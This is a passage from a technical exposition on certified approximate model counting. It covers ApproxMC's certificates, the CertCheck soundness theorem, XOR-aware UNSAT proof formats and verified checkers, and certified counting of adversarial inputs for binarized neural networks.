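bits. With 100 projected variables and nine rounds, this is $9 \times 99 \times 101 = 89{,}991$ bits, or about 11 kilobytes. The number grows with the square of $|S|$, and 10,000 variables would need about 900 million bits. Most of them go unused. A round that stops after 15 constraints ignores the other 84 or 9,984, but nobody knows before the run where it will stop.

It is important that the counter can't choose the bits. If it could, it might begin every round with a constraint that requires an odd number of true variables from an empty subset. No assignment satisfies this constraint, because zero is even, so the cell would be empty after one step and the estimate would be $2 \times 0 = 0$. All the evidence in the certificate would be genuine, so CertCheck would accept a count of 0 even for a formula with a million solutions. If the formula described the inputs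 on which a network violates a safety property, the user would have a certified report that there are no such inputs. With fair bits and 100 variables, a given constraint takes this form with probability $2^{-101}$.

The theorem also assumes that the formula is fixed before the bits are drawn, so a careful user would draw them only after the formula is final. The guarantee does not cover a case where someone sees the bits first and then writes a formula to suit them, for instance one whose solutions mostly violate the first few constraints.

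### The certificate for one round

ApproxMC starts its rounds only if the formula has at least as many solutions as the threshold. The certificate supports this by listing that many solutions. If the formula has fewer, a complete list and one UNSAT proof that no others exist are enough to certify the count, which is exact.

For each round, the evidence that CertCheck needs consists of four things:

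1. The number $m$ of constraints at which the round stopped.
2. At least as many solutions as the threshold that satisfy the formula and the first $m - 1$ constraints. They must all differ on $S$.
3. A list of every solution, up to differences outside $S$, that satisfies the formula and the first $m$ constraints. This list must be shorter than the threshold.
4. An UNSAT proof that the second list is complete.

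CertCheck tests the listed solutions by evaluating each one on the clauses and constraints, which is quick. The UNSAT proof is for a new formula, which CertCheck builds by adding the first $m$ constraints and one clause for each solution in the second list to the original formula. Each added clause excludes all assignments that agree with its solution on $S$. If the new formula is unsatisfiable, the cell contains no other solutions, so the length of the list is the size of the cell.

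The certificate that ApproxMCCert writes contains only the first three items, so Tan and colleagues call it partial. CertCheck gets the UNSAT proofs from a separate pipeline, which solves each of these formulas again and runs a verified checker on the resulting proof. The counter's own solver therefore doesn't have to log proofs while it is counting, but the pipeline has to repeat the hardest solver calls.

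The two lists are enough for CertCheck to establish $m$, regardless of how the counter found it. Because cells only shrink, the first list shows that the round couldn't have stopped before $m$, and the second, with its UNSAT proof, shows that it stops at $m$.

This saves a lot of work because ApproxMC finds $m$ in a complicated way. It combines a search near a promising value with a galloping search, which moves in growing steps, and a binary search. It uses the SAT solver as a library so that facts learned in one call speed up later ones. It also caches old solutions, since any solution that satisfies $m + 1$ constraints also satisfies the first $m$. A correctness proof for the program would have to cover all of this. With certificates, a mistake in any of it can at worst lead to a certificate that CertCheck rejects.

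Tan and colleagues put the number of solver calls that ApproxMC makes at

$$O\!\left(\varepsilon^{-2} \cdot \log n \cdot \log \delta^{-1}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of projected variables. The three factors come from listing solutions up to the threshold, from trying about $\log n$ values of $m$ in each round, and from the number of rounds. Only $O(\log \delta^{-1})$ of the calls require an UNSAT proof, because CertCheck needs one per round. Any other cell that the counter examined on the way to $m$ is irrelevant to the result.

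At the common settings, this comes to nine UNSAT proofs and at most 1,378 listed solutions: 73 at the start, then 73 and up to 72 more in each round. Lowering $\delta$ from 0.2 to 0.01 would require between sixty and seventy rounds, by the same binomial calculation as before, with one UNSAT proof per round. The number of proofs would be the same for a hundred projected variables as for a hundred thousand, although each proof is usually harder to find for a larger formula.

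### Two pigeons and five holes

Tan and colleagues illustrate the certificate with a small formula about two pigeons and five holes. It has ten variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Each pigeon must sit in at least one hole, and no hole may contain both pigeons. A pigeon may occupy several holes, which keeps the clauses simple.

We can count the solutions by hand. Each hole is empty, or contains the first pigeon, or contains the second, which gives $3^5 = 243$ arrangements. In $2^5 = 32$ of them the first pigeon has no hole, and in another 32 the second has none. Subtracting both groups removes the arrangement with no pigeons twice, so we add it back once:

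$$3^5 - 2 \cdot 2^5 + 1 = 180.$$

Nine rounds on this formula need $9 \times 9 \times 11 = 891$ random bits.

Suppose the first constraint in some round requires the first pigeon to occupy an even number of holes, and the next requires the second pigeon to occupy an odd number. After the first constraint, 75 solutions remain, just above the threshold of 73, so the round continues. After both constraints, 45 remain, and the round stops with $m = 2$ and an estimate of $4 \times 45 = 180$, which happens to be exactly right. The certificate for this round would contain the number 2, a list of 73 of the 75 solutions, and a list of all 45.

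A wrong certificate would fail here. If the counter reports $m = 1$, it needs an UNSAT proof that fewer than 73 solutions remain after one constraint, and no such proof exists because 75 remain. If it reports $m = 3$, it has to list 73 solutions that satisfy two constraints, but only 45 exist. If it misses one solution and lists 44, the missing one still satisfies the formula that should be unsatisfiable. If it pads a list by repeating a solution, two entries agree on $S$, where all entries must differ.

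This formula produced the count of 184 mentioned earlier. The median of nine estimates is one of the nine, so at least one round must have returned 184. With a cell below the threshold, a round can return 184 only by finding 46 solutions after two constraints or 23 after three. CertCheck would also have accepted 120 or 240 if the random bits had led to them, and both, like 184, are in the permitted range from 100 to 324.

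### What an accepted count guarantees

The theorem about CertCheck is called certcheck_prob in the paper, and its counterpart in the archive entry is certcheck_sound. The theorem treats the untrusted counter as an arbitrary function from a seed $r$, which contains all the random bits of a run, to a certificate. The function could be ApproxMCCert, a buggy version of it, or a program written to mislead the user.

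The first half of the theorem bounds the probability of accepting a wrong count:

$$\Pr_r\left[\text{CertCheck accepts, and the count is outside the tolerance}\right] \le \delta.$$

The second half says that if CertCheck accepts the counter's certificate for every possible seed, then the count is within the tolerance with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

For each seed, the specification returns one count, and CertCheck can accept only that count. It can therefore accept a wrong count only on a seed for which the specification returns a wrong count. By the theorem about ApproxMC, such seeds have a total probability of at most $\delta$. If CertCheck accepts on every seed, its output always equals the specification's, so it is correct with the same probability as the specification.

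The argument also explains why the counter can safely see the bits in advance. A counter written to mislead can detect the seeds on which the specification is wrong, but it can't create more of them. On the remaining seeds, it can only withhold a valid certificate. This doesn't affect the bound in the first half of the theorem, which limits accepted wrong counts as a fraction of all runs, not of accepted runs.

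CertCheck relies on the separate pipeline for its UNSAT proofs, so the guarantee also requires that this pipeline never accepts a satisfiable formula as unsatisfiable. Isabelle extracts the rest of CertCheck's code from the verified definitions.

The theorem does not rule out a useless checker. A program that rejected every certificate would satisfy the first half because it would never accept anything, and the second half would not rule it out. Experiments are needed to show whether CertCheck accepts certificates from real runs within a reasonable time.

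### How many counts it could certify

Tan and colleagues tested the two programs on 1,896 formulas with $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$. The counter and the checker each had 5,000 seconds and 16 gigabytes of memory per formula.

| Stage | Formulas |
|---|---|
| In the test set | 1,896 |
| Counted by ApproxMC | 1,211 |
| Counted by ApproxMCCert, with a certificate | 1,202 |
| Accepted by CertCheck | 1,018 |
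| Check ran out of time | 46 |
| Check ran out of memory | 138 |

The counter solved only nine fewer formulas when it also had to write certificates. CertCheck accepted 84.7% of the certificates. The last three rows add up to 1,202, the total number of certificates, so every failure came from the limits on time or memory, and CertCheck did not reject any certificate as wrong. Three quarters of the failures were due to memory, so a longer time limit alone could have let CertCheck verify the counts for at most 46 more formulas.

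Checking took 4.6 times as long as counting on average, even though the certificate leaves out most of the counter's work. This is probably because the counter's solver keeps learned information from one call to the next, while the pipeline starts afresh on each UNSAT formula and must also write and check a proof. Users should therefore expect a certified count to take between five and six times as much computation as an uncertified one.

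The programs, source code and scripts for repeating the experiment are available in *Artifact of CAV24 Paper* (2024).

### Faster counting without certificates

The comparison didn't use the fastest available version of ApproxMC. With rounding and independent-support preprocessing added, the uncertified program solved 1,787 of the 1,896 formulas, at least 769 more than had a fully checked certificate. The 84.7% figure therefore greatly understates the gap between what people can count and what they can certify.

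Rounding adjusts the cell counts so that the program can reach the same $\delta$ with fewer rounds. The Isabelle proof doesn't cover this, because its bound of 0.36 applies to a round without rounding. To cover it, someone would have to prove new bounds and then change CertCheck to apply the same adjustment. *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (2025) proposes a method for choosing the parameters in the correctness proofs of approximate counters. This might make such a proof easier to plan, but Isabelle would still have to check it.

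Independent-support preprocessing looks for a smaller set of variables that determines the rest of $S$ in every solution. Counting over the smaller set gives the same number, and the XOR constraints become shorter and easier for the solver. For example, the formula $g \leftrightarrow (p \land q)$ has 4 solutions over all three variables, and also 4 over $\{p, q\}$, since $p$ and $q$ determine $g$. A faulty preprocessor that kept $\{g, p\}$ would lead to a count of 3, because the two solutions that differ only in $q$ would be counted as one.

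Errors of this kind always make the count too small, which is dangerous if the solutions are inputs that violate a safety property. CertCheck can't detect them if it receives the smaller set as its $S$, because it would then correctly certify a count over the wrong set. A certificate for this step seems feasible. The smaller set determines a variable if no two solutions agree on the set but differ on the variable, and an UNSAT proof can again show this.

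No certified version of either technique seems to have appeared by October 2026. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) extended the 2024 programs to a new kind of constraint but kept the same framework, including its dependence on trusted random bits. Fichte and Szeider's October 2026 review of certified counting lists ApproxMCCert as the only entry for approximate counts. For now, a user can run the preprocessor by hand and give ApproxMCCert the smaller set, but then has to trust that the preprocessor's output is correct.

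### Counting without random bits

A deterministic algorithm would also avoid the need for trusted bits. Its certificate can prove that the count is within tolerance, with no probability of failure. Meel and colleagues worked out what this approach would require.

The starting point is an algorithm that Larry Stockmeyer published in 1983. For $m = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, it checks whether there are $m$ hash functions, each sorting the assignments into $2^m$ cells, such that every solution is alone in its cell under at least one of them. If such functions exist, there are at most $m \cdot 2^m$ solutions, because a function and a cell together identify a solution. Such functions always exist if there are at most $2^{m-2}$ solutions, so the smallest $m$ for which they exist bounds the count from both sides. The algorithm applies this to $\log n$ copies of the formula joined together, where $n$ here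 is the number of variables in the formula, then takes a root. The result is within a factor of 16 of the true count.

A yes answer is easy to certify because the hash functions themselves are the certificate. The no answer at $m - 1$ is harder because the auditor (Meel and colleagues' term for the checker) has to establish that no choice of hash functions would have worked. To do this, the auditor has to decide whether, for all hash functions, there exist two solutions that collide. The formula for this question has on the order of $n^2 \log^2 n$ variables.

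Meel and colleagues replace the "no" answer with a "yes" answer to a different question. They look for $m + 1$ hash functions such that every cell receives a solution under at least one of them. If such functions exist, there are at least $2^m/(m+1)$ solutions, since each solution can fill at most $m + 1$ cells. The auditor has explicit hash functions for both the upper and lower bounds, and checks that the two values of $m$ differ by at most 7, which keeps the bounds close. The auditor's question shrinks to about $n \log n$ variables.

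However, this makes the counter's task harder, because it has to find hash functions that put at least one solution in every cell. A SAT solver decides whether an assignment exists, while this problem has three layers of quantifiers. There must exist hash functions such that, for all cells, there exists a solution in the cell. Solvers for such quantified formulas exist, but the formulas here would be enormous. An intermediate version, in which the hash function must put between $1{,}024n$ and $16{,}384n$ solutions into every cell, has an audit with on the order of $n^2$ variables, which comes to about 174 million for $n = 100$ once constants are included.

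Tan and colleagues note that this line of work has produced no practical implementation. The factor of 16 is also much looser than ApproxMC's guarantee. For the two pigeons, it would allow any count from 12 to 2,880. Using more copies of the formula would narrow the range but make the resulting formula larger.

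## Proving that a cell holds no further solutions

In every round, CertCheck needs an UNSAT proof that the counter listed every solution in the final cell. SAT solvers routinely produce UNSAT proofs, but the formulas here combine ordinary clauses with long XOR constraints, which the standard proof formats handle badly. With the best existing tools, Tan and colleagues could check only about half of their 1,202 certificates. They built a new proof format and checker, with which they could check 1,018.

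### Why clauses are a poor language for parity

We can write an XOR constraint as an equation. For example, $x \oplus y \oplus z = 1$ requires an odd number of the three variables to be true, and $x \oplus y \oplus z = 0$ requires an even number. To express an XOR over $n$ variables in clauses, we have to rule out the $2^{n-1}$ settings with the wrong parity. A clause that leaves out one of the variables treats both of its values alike, and flipping one variable always changes the parity, so such a clause would also rule out a permitted setting. Each clause must therefore contain all $n$ variables and can rule out only one setting, which means that the XOR needs $2^{n-1}$ clauses. For $x \oplus y \oplus z = 1$ these are

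$$(x \lor y \lor z)(x \lor \neg y \lor \neg z)(\neg x \lor y \lor \neg z)(\neg x \lor \neg y \lor z).$$

ApproxMC's constraints are much longer because each one includes each variable in $S$ with probability 1/2. With 100 projected variables, a typical constraint contains about 50 and would need $2^{49}$ clauses, or about 563 trillion.

New variables make the formula much shorter. An encoder can cut the XOR into a chain that starts with $x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus t_1 = 0$ and $t_1 \oplus x_3 \oplus t_2 = 0$, where each $t_i$ stores the parity so far. A 50-variable XOR becomes 48 short ones with four clauses each, which takes 192 clauses and 47 new variables. The original variables determine the new ones, so the change doesn't affect whether the formula has a solution.

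The reasoning stays long, though. The natural way to work with parity is to add equations, as in this example from Beame and Sun (2026), in *Extending CDCL to disjunctions of parity equations*:

$$[x \oplus y = 0] + [y \oplus z = 1] = [x \oplus z = 1].$$

The variable $y$ appears twice and cancels. Gauss–Jordan elimination solves a whole system of XORs by repeating this step, and CryptoMiniSat, the solver inside ApproxMC, combines it with ordinary clause reasoning. A proof written in clauses needs two derivations even for the small addition above, one for $x \lor z$ and one for $\neg x \lor \neg z$. The sum of two random 50-variable XORs also has about 50 variables, so without new variables a proof would have to derive another $2^{49}$ clauses. Introducing new variables avoids this, but the proof then has to build a new chain for the sum and connect it to the old ones.

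For years, solvers that could add XORs could not prove those steps correct. *DRAT proofs for XOR reasoning* (Rebola Pardo, 2016) reported that none of the leading solvers could produce proofs for XOR reasoning, although 71% of the application formulas in the 2014 SAT Competition contained XORs.

### Reverse unit propagation

An UNSAT proof is a list of clauses, each of which follows from the formula and the earlier clauses. It ends with the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. The usual test for a new clause is reverse unit propagation (RUP). The checker assumes that every literal of the new clause is false. Whenever all but one of a known clause's literals are false, it sets the remaining literal to true. If it reaches a clause whose literals are all false, the assumption contradicts the known clauses, so the new clause follows from them.

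*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives a short example with four clauses:

$$(1)\; x \lor y \qquad (2)\; x \lor \neg y \qquad (3)\; \neg x \lor y \qquad (4)\; \neg x \lor \neg y$$

Two lines are enough to refute them.

- Line 5 adds the clause $x$ with the hint "1, 2". Assume that $x$ is false. Clause 1 then forces $y$ to be true, which makes clause 2 false.
- Line 6 adds the empty clause with the hint "5, 3, 4". There is nothing to assume. Clause 5 forces $x$, clause 3 forces $y$, and clause 4 is false.

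An LRAT proof includes hints that list which clauses the checker should use and in what order. The older DRAT format omits these hints, so a DRAT checker has to search for the right clauses. Without that search, an LRAT checker is small enough for someone to prove correct.

The same four clauses can also be refuted in one step by adding XOR equations, which RUP does not do. Clauses 1 and 4 together are equivalent to $x \oplus y = 1$, and clauses 2 and 3 to $x \oplus y = 0$. Adding the two equations gives $0 = 1$.

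### Proof steps for XORs

Tan and colleagues' format, XLRUP, keeps the RUP lines with their hints and lets a proof contain XORs as well as clauses. It has one step for adding XORs and two for deriving clauses from XORs and XORs from clauses.

The checker adds XORs as packed bytes, so the processor can combine many variables in one instruction. An XOR over 100 variables fits in 13 bytes. A proof can record the sum of two XORs in one line, however many variables they have.

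A proof can also derive a clause from an XOR. For example, $x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus x_3 = 1$ implies $x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3$, because at least one variable must be true for the sum to be odd. The solver only has to write out the clauses that its search uses, not all $2^{n-1}$ clauses of an XOR over $n$ variables. In Yang and colleagues' extended version of CryptoMiniSat, the solver records when an XOR forces a value or causes a conflict, and writes the corresponding clause only if conflict analysis needs it. If an XOR over 50 variables contributes to a thousand conflicts, the proof needs on the order of a thousand of its 563 trillion clauses.

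A proof can also derive an XOR from clauses. Deriving an XOR of $n$ variables can take up to $2^{n-1}$ clauses, so this is practical only for short XORs. It is still useful because many formulas contain short XORs written as clauses, which the solver can recover and add to the random XORs.

CryptoMiniSat needed substantial changes to log these steps. An earlier version kept a clause form of every XOR in memory, often hundreds of thousands of clauses in total, and workarounds for this overhead had hidden a bug. The new version creates these clauses when the proof needs them and deletes them afterwards.

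### A five-step proof

Tan and colleagues illustrate the format with a formula that has three clauses and one XOR:

$$(1)\; x_1 \lor x_2 \qquad (2)\; \neg x_1 \lor \neg x_2 \qquad (3)\; \neg x_3 \qquad \text{XOR: } x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus \neg x_3 = 1$$

The proof numbers clauses and XORs separately.

| Step | What it adds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | XOR 1: $x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus \neg x_3 = 1$ | Copied from the formula |
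| 2 | XOR 2: $x_1 \oplus x_2 = 1$ | Clauses 1 and 2 |
| 3 | XOR 3: $x_3 = 1$ | Sum of XORs 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Clause 4: $x_3$ | XOR 3 |
| 5 | Clause 5: the empty clause | RUP with clauses 3 and 4 |

In step 2, clause 1 rules out $x_1$ and $x_2$ both being false, and clause 2 rules out both being true, so exactly one of them is true, which is XOR 2.

For step 3, it helps to remove the negation from XOR 1. Negating a variable flips the parity, so XOR 1 is the same as $x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus x_3 = 0$. Adding XOR 2 cancels $x_1$ and $x_2$, which leaves $x_3 = 1$.

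Step 4 restates this equation as a clause, because RUP works only on clauses. In step 5, clause 3 forces $x_3$ to be false, which makes clause 4 false, so the formula has no solution.

In a real check, the formula would also include one clause for each solution on the counter's list, and the random XORs would be far longer.

### From the solver to a verified checker

CryptoMiniSat solves the formula and writes a proof in the FRAT-XOR format. A second program, FRAT-xor, converts the proof to XLRUP, and a third, cake_xlrup, checks the converted proof.

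FRAT-XOR extends FRAT, a format that Baek, Carneiro and Heule (2022) designed in *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* so that solvers could supply some of the information LRAT requires and leave the rest to a converter. In the example above, CryptoMiniSat gives the reasons for steps 2 to 4 but writes step 5 without a hint. The converter FRAT-xor adds the hint "3, 4" and removes clauses from the proof after their last use. It does not check the XOR steps.

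The user doesn't have to trust CryptoMiniSat or FRAT-xor. If CryptoMiniSat adds two XORs incorrectly, or if FRAT-xor supplies the wrong hint or deletes a clause too early, the checker cannot confirm the affected step and rejects the proof.

The user has to trust cake_xlrup, which its developers proved correct in HOL4 down to the machine code. Proofs about checkers often cover only the algorithm. An unverified tool then turns the algorithm into source code, someone adds code to read files, and an ordinary compiler translates the result. Any of these steps can introduce a bug. With CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, the proof covers these steps too. CakeML's proofs also cover memory management and arithmetic on large integers.

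*Verified Proof Checking*, a page by CakeML's developers, lists what the user must still trust: HOL4 itself, the definitions of how the checker reads a formula and what the formula means, and a mathematical model of the processor and its connection to the operating system. The developers built cake_xlrup from cake_lpr, which the annual SAT competitions use to check solvers' answers.

### The gap between Isabelle and HOL4

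The theorem about CertCheck is in Isabelle, and the theorem about cake_xlrup is in HOL4. The Isabelle theorem treats the UNSAT checker as an unknown function called check_unsat and assumes that

$$\text{check\_unsat}(F) \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathrm{sol}(F) = \emptyset.$$

The theorem assumes that if the function returns yes for a formula, the formula has no solutions. The function doesn't have to return yes for every unsatisfiable formula, so the theorem still holds when a checker runs out of time.

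Tan and colleagues made this an assumption for practical reasons. Testing a listed solution and writing the clause that excludes it are simple enough to implement efficiently within Isabelle. Fast verified checkers for UNSAT proofs are harder to build and still an active research area, so the team wanted to reuse other people's work. The assumption also lets a user replace the checker without changing the theorem.

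The HOL4 theorem is meant to satisfy the assumption, but no proof in either system connects the theorem to the assumption. Someone has to confirm by other means that both systems give a formula the same meaning and that CertCheck sends the right formula to the pipeline. CertCheck's verified part builds this formula in memory, but code outside the proof passes it to the pipeline and reads the answer.

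Suppose $S$ contains only the variables $x$ and $y$, and the counter lists a solution with $x$ true and $y$ false. The clause $\neg x \lor y$ excludes this solution. If the additional code dropped the last literal, the clause would become $\neg x$ and exclude every solution with $x$ true. The pipeline could then correctly prove the formula unsatisfiable even though the counter had missed a solution. Both theorems would still hold, but CertCheck would accept an incomplete list.

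A sign error would be easier to notice than a lost literal. In the input format, a minus sign in an XOR flips its parity. If CertCheck and the pipeline interpreted the sign differently, the pipeline would examine the wrong cell. That cell would usually contain solutions not on the list, so most checks would fail. The 1,018 accepted certificates are therefore some evidence against a sign error, but not against a lost literal, which makes checks succeed too easily.

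CertCheck is also less fully verified than cake_xlrup. Isabelle exports CertCheck's code to Standard ML, and the developers compile it together with the code that reads files and calls the pipeline. Closing the gap completely would require bringing both proofs into one system and extending them to the machine code.

### Four ways to check the same certificates

Because CertCheck accepts any UNSAT checker, Tan and colleagues could compare their pipeline with three existing approaches on the same 1,202 certificates, with the same time and memory limits as before. The last column gives the average time in seconds, counting each failure as 10,000 seconds, twice the time limit.

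| Pipeline | Certificates checked | Share | Average with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL with LRAT proofs | 527 | 43.8% | 5,742 |
| MiniSat with pseudo-Boolean proofs | 563 | 46.8% | 5,659 |
| CryptoMiniSat with BDD-based proofs | 623 | 51.8% | 5,027 |
| CryptoMiniSat with native XOR proofs | 1,018 | 84.7% | 1,743 |

CaDiCaL is a leading SAT solver that works on clauses throughout. Pollitt, Fleury and Biere (2023) made it write LRAT proofs directly, with the hints already included, so a lack of hints doesn't explain its low result. Without the penalties in the averages, CaDiCaL needed about 290 seconds per successful certificate, not much more than the native pipeline's 250 seconds. This suggests that it did well on the easier certificates and failed on those that needed real parity reasoning.

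The pseudo-Boolean approach replaces clauses with inequalities over 0-1 variables. It can state $x \oplus y \oplus z = 1$ as $x + y + z = 1 + 2t$, where $t$ is a new bit, and can add such equations directly. *Certifying Parity Reasoning Efficiently* (2022), by Gocht and Nordström, reports that this reduced proof sizes and checking times by orders of magnitude compared with DRAT. However, the pseudo-Boolean method ran with MiniSat, a much older solver, so the result reflects the solver as well as the proof format.

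The BDD-based approach uses CryptoMiniSat but translates its XOR reasoning back into clauses. A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a graph that tests variables in order. For an XOR, it stays small because it only needs to track whether the number of true variables so far is odd. In *Proof Generation for CDCL Solvers Using Gauss-Jordan Elimination* (2023), Soos and Bryant used BDDs to justify each addition of XORs in standard clause proofs, which existing verified checkers can read.

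The two CryptoMiniSat rows give the fairest comparison of proof formats because the underlying solver is similar. With the native format, 395 more certificates passed, and proofs were smaller by a factor of 30 on average and up to 8,251. These ratios cover only formulas that the BDD-based pipeline certified, with a 600-second limit for producing the proofs. The difference may be larger on the formulas it failed to certify.

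The developers of the native format ran this comparison themselves, but they released their tools and used a public set of formulas. They also consider their limits strict, since SAT competitions typically give checkers about ten times the resources they give solvers. They suggest checking the nine rounds in parallel. This would shorten the wait but probably wouldn't help with the 138 certificates whose checks ran out of memory, because each proof would still need as much memory.

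### Newer work on XOR proofs

Unlike CryptoMiniSat, Beame and Sun's 2026 solver, Xorcle, can learn ORs of XORs, such as $\neg(x \oplus y) \lor (y \oplus z)$. XLRUP can't express these directly because each of its lines is either a clause or an XOR. Translating them would require new variables, which XLRUP proofs can't introduce. Beame and Sun therefore created a new format, LRUP(⊕), in which XORs can take the place of literals.

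In the Xorcle paper's tests, Xorcle solved more of the cryptographic formulas than any other solver. The paper reports no tests on ApproxMC's certificates, describes its proof checker as basic, and doesn't claim that the checker has been verified. Memory could also be a problem because, by default, Xorcle stores one bit per variable for every equation, even an equation with a single variable. A formula with 100,000 variables and 300,000 three-literal clauses would take about 11 gigabytes before the search began. Xorcle has a more compact option, but it is usually slower.

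Pseudo-Boolean tools have also developed since the comparison. VeriPB's 2026 documentation describes a division of work similar to the native pipeline's, in which VeriPB converts a proof into a simpler form and a verified checker called CakePB checks it. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* page lists VeriPB and two clause-based checkers as options for proofs in the 2026 main track, but no native XOR format. Solver teams that want their XOR reasoning checked there therefore have a reason to support VeriPB. Pairing VeriPB with a stronger solver than MiniSat could improve on MiniSat's 563 certificates, but nobody seems to have rerun the comparison that way, so the native format still has the best published result on these certificates.

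## Certified counting for binarized neural networks

CertCheck did much worse on formulas that describe neural networks than on the general test set. Yang and colleagues ran ApproxMCCert and CertCheck on 960 questions about the robustness of binarized neural networks and got a fully certified count for only 41. They then built new versions of the tools that keep each neuron as a single constraint, which certified 827.

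### The 960 questions

The questions come from NPAQ, the 2019 BNN counting tool. Baluta and colleagues trained BNNs to recognize handwritten digits from the standard MNIST image collection. They shrank every image to 10 × 10 black-or-white pixels, so each input has 100 bits. They used four network shapes, each with ten output neurons, one per digit.

| Network | Neurons in the hidden layers | Weights and biases | Accuracy on test images |
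|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH1 | 100 | 11,110 | 76% |
| ARCH2 | 50, 20 | 6,280 | 79% |
| ARCH3 | 100, 50 | 15,660 | 80% |
| ARCH4 | 200, 100, 100 | 51,410 | 88% |

For each of four networks, Baluta and colleagues picked 30 test images and asked how many nearby images get a different label. They asked this four times per image, for up to two changed pixels and for exactly three, four and five, which gives 4 × 30 × 4 = 480 questions. The other 480 are about networks hardened by extra training on adversarial inputs. The researchers hardened each network in two ways, saved two snapshots of each hardened version, and asked about up to two changed pixels.

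NPAQ encoded each question as a CNF formula and passed it to ApproxMC3, then the current version of ApproxMC, with $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$. ApproxMC3 counted 934 of the 960 formulas within limits of 24 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory per formula. It produced no certificates, so users had to trust the encoder, the counter and the solver inside the counter. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2020) later published the formulas as a benchmark set for model counters.

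The counts were meant to support comparisons between networks. Baluta and colleagues found, for example, that hardened networks had more adversarial inputs than plain ones in 11 of 16 cases. The largest difference was an average of 961 against 518, a factor of 1.86. At $\varepsilon = 0.8$, two estimates of the same number can differ by a factor of 3.24, so the guarantee alone cannot settle such comparisons. The actual errors were probably much smaller than the guarantee allows, since tightening $\varepsilon$ from 0.8 to 0.1 on three other formulas changed the counts by only about 10%.

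### Why the general tools certified so few

NPAQ uses sorting circuits to translate neurons into clauses. To state that at least $k$ of $n$ literals are true, it encodes a circuit that sorts their values so that the true ones come first, then requires the $k$-th output to be true. The smallest such circuit has two inputs and can encode $x_1 + x_3 \ge 2$. Its outputs are $y_1$ and $y_2$, and $y_2$ can be true only if both inputs are true. The clauses leave $y_1$ free, so the count has to be projected onto $x_1$ and $x_3$.

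Larger circuits need many gates, and every gate adds helper variables. The number of variables and clauses for one neuron grows like $n \log^2 k$. Without helper variables, a neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 would need far more clauses, about $2 \times 10^{29}$. Even with them, NPAQ's formulas reached about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses.

ApproxMC can handle this because its XOR constraints use only the variables in $S$. The certificate is a bigger problem because CertCheck tests each listed solution by evaluating it on every clause. The clauses contain the helpers, so the certificate has to give a value for every variable. At the common settings, a certificate can list up to 1,378 solutions, which with 3.5 million variables means about 4.8 billion values. The largest network has only 100 input bits and 410 neurons. If the formula had one variable for each of these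 and some more for the property, a certificate with the same number of solutions would contain fewer than a million values.

ApproxMCCert counted 663 of the 960 formulas and wrote a certificate for each, but CertCheck could process only 41 of these certificates within its limits. Yang and colleagues trace the problem to the size of the listed assignments, which take up disk space and use memory and time. A smaller format could perhaps omit the helpers and have the checker recompute them, but the UNSAT proofs would still be about formulas with millions of clauses.

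### Keeping each neuron whole

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, built a SAT solver, MiniSatCS, that reasons about neurons directly instead of encoding them as clauses. It cannot write UNSAT proofs, because the standard proof formats have no step for a neuron, and it lacks the native support for XOR constraints that ApproxMC needs. Yang and colleagues later added support for neurons to CryptoMiniSat, which already supported XORs. The result, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, is the first solver to handle clauses, XORs and BNN constraints together.

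For each neuron, the solver keeps two counters while it searches. One is the number $t$ of input literals that are true so far, and the other is the number $u$ that have no value yet. With a threshold of $k$, four rules cover everything the solver can conclude from one neuron:

- If $t \ge k$, the output must be true.
- If $t + u < k$, the output must be false.
- If the output is true and $t + u = k$, all unassigned literals must be true.
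- If the output is false and $t = k - 1$, all unassigned literals must be false.

If the output already has the opposite value in either of the first two cases, the solver has found a conflict and must backtrack.

The neuron from the introduction, $x_1 + \neg x_2 + x_3 \ge 2 \leftrightarrow x_4$, has $k = 2$ and shows all these cases.

| Known values | $t$ | $u$ | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
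| $x_1$ true | 1 | 2 | Nothing yet |
| $x_1$ true, $x_2$ false | 2 | 1 | $x_4$ is true |
| $x_1$ false, $x_2$ true | 0 | 1 | $x_4$ is false |
| $x_4$ true, $x_1$ false | 0 | 2 | $x_2$ is false and $x_3$ is true |
| $x_4$ false, $x_3$ true | 1 | 2 | $x_1$ is false and $x_2$ is true |
| $x_4$ false, $x_1$ and $x_3$ true | 2 | 1 | Conflict |

The literal $\neg x_2$ counts as true when $x_2$ is false, which is easy to get wrong. Yang and colleagues made this kind of mistake in their solver and found it because of the certificates.

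The solver applies these rules together with ordinary clause reasoning. It applies Gauss–Jordan elimination to the XORs only when the clauses and neurons have produced no conflict. As with XORs, the solver writes out a clause from a neuron only when conflict analysis needs it, and it keeps this clause as short as possible. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, and 80 of its literals are true although its output is false. Any 50 of the true literals explain the conflict, so the clause has 51 literals, including the output. MiniSatCS would include all 80 true literals, which makes the clause longer, so it excludes fewer assignments.

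There is also an option between clauses and whole neurons. A pseudo-Boolean solver can express a neuron as two inequalities. For the small neuron, these are

$$x_1 + \neg x_2 + x_3 + 2\,\neg x_4 \ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \neg x_1 + x_2 + \neg x_3 + 2\,x_4 \ge 2.$$

If $x_4$ is true, the second inequality holds automatically and the first requires two true literals. If $x_4$ is false, the first holds automatically and the second requires two false literals. This form also needs no helpers. Yang and colleagues tested it as an alternative.

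### A proof that uses a neuron

The XLRUP proof format needed one new kind of step, which derives a clause from a neuron. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with an unsatisfiable formula that contains the small neuron, three clauses and an XOR:

$$(1)\; x_1 \lor \neg x_2 \qquad (2)\; \neg x_1 \lor x_3 \qquad (3)\; \neg x_4 \qquad \text{XOR: } x_1 \oplus \neg x_2 \oplus \neg x_3 = 1$$

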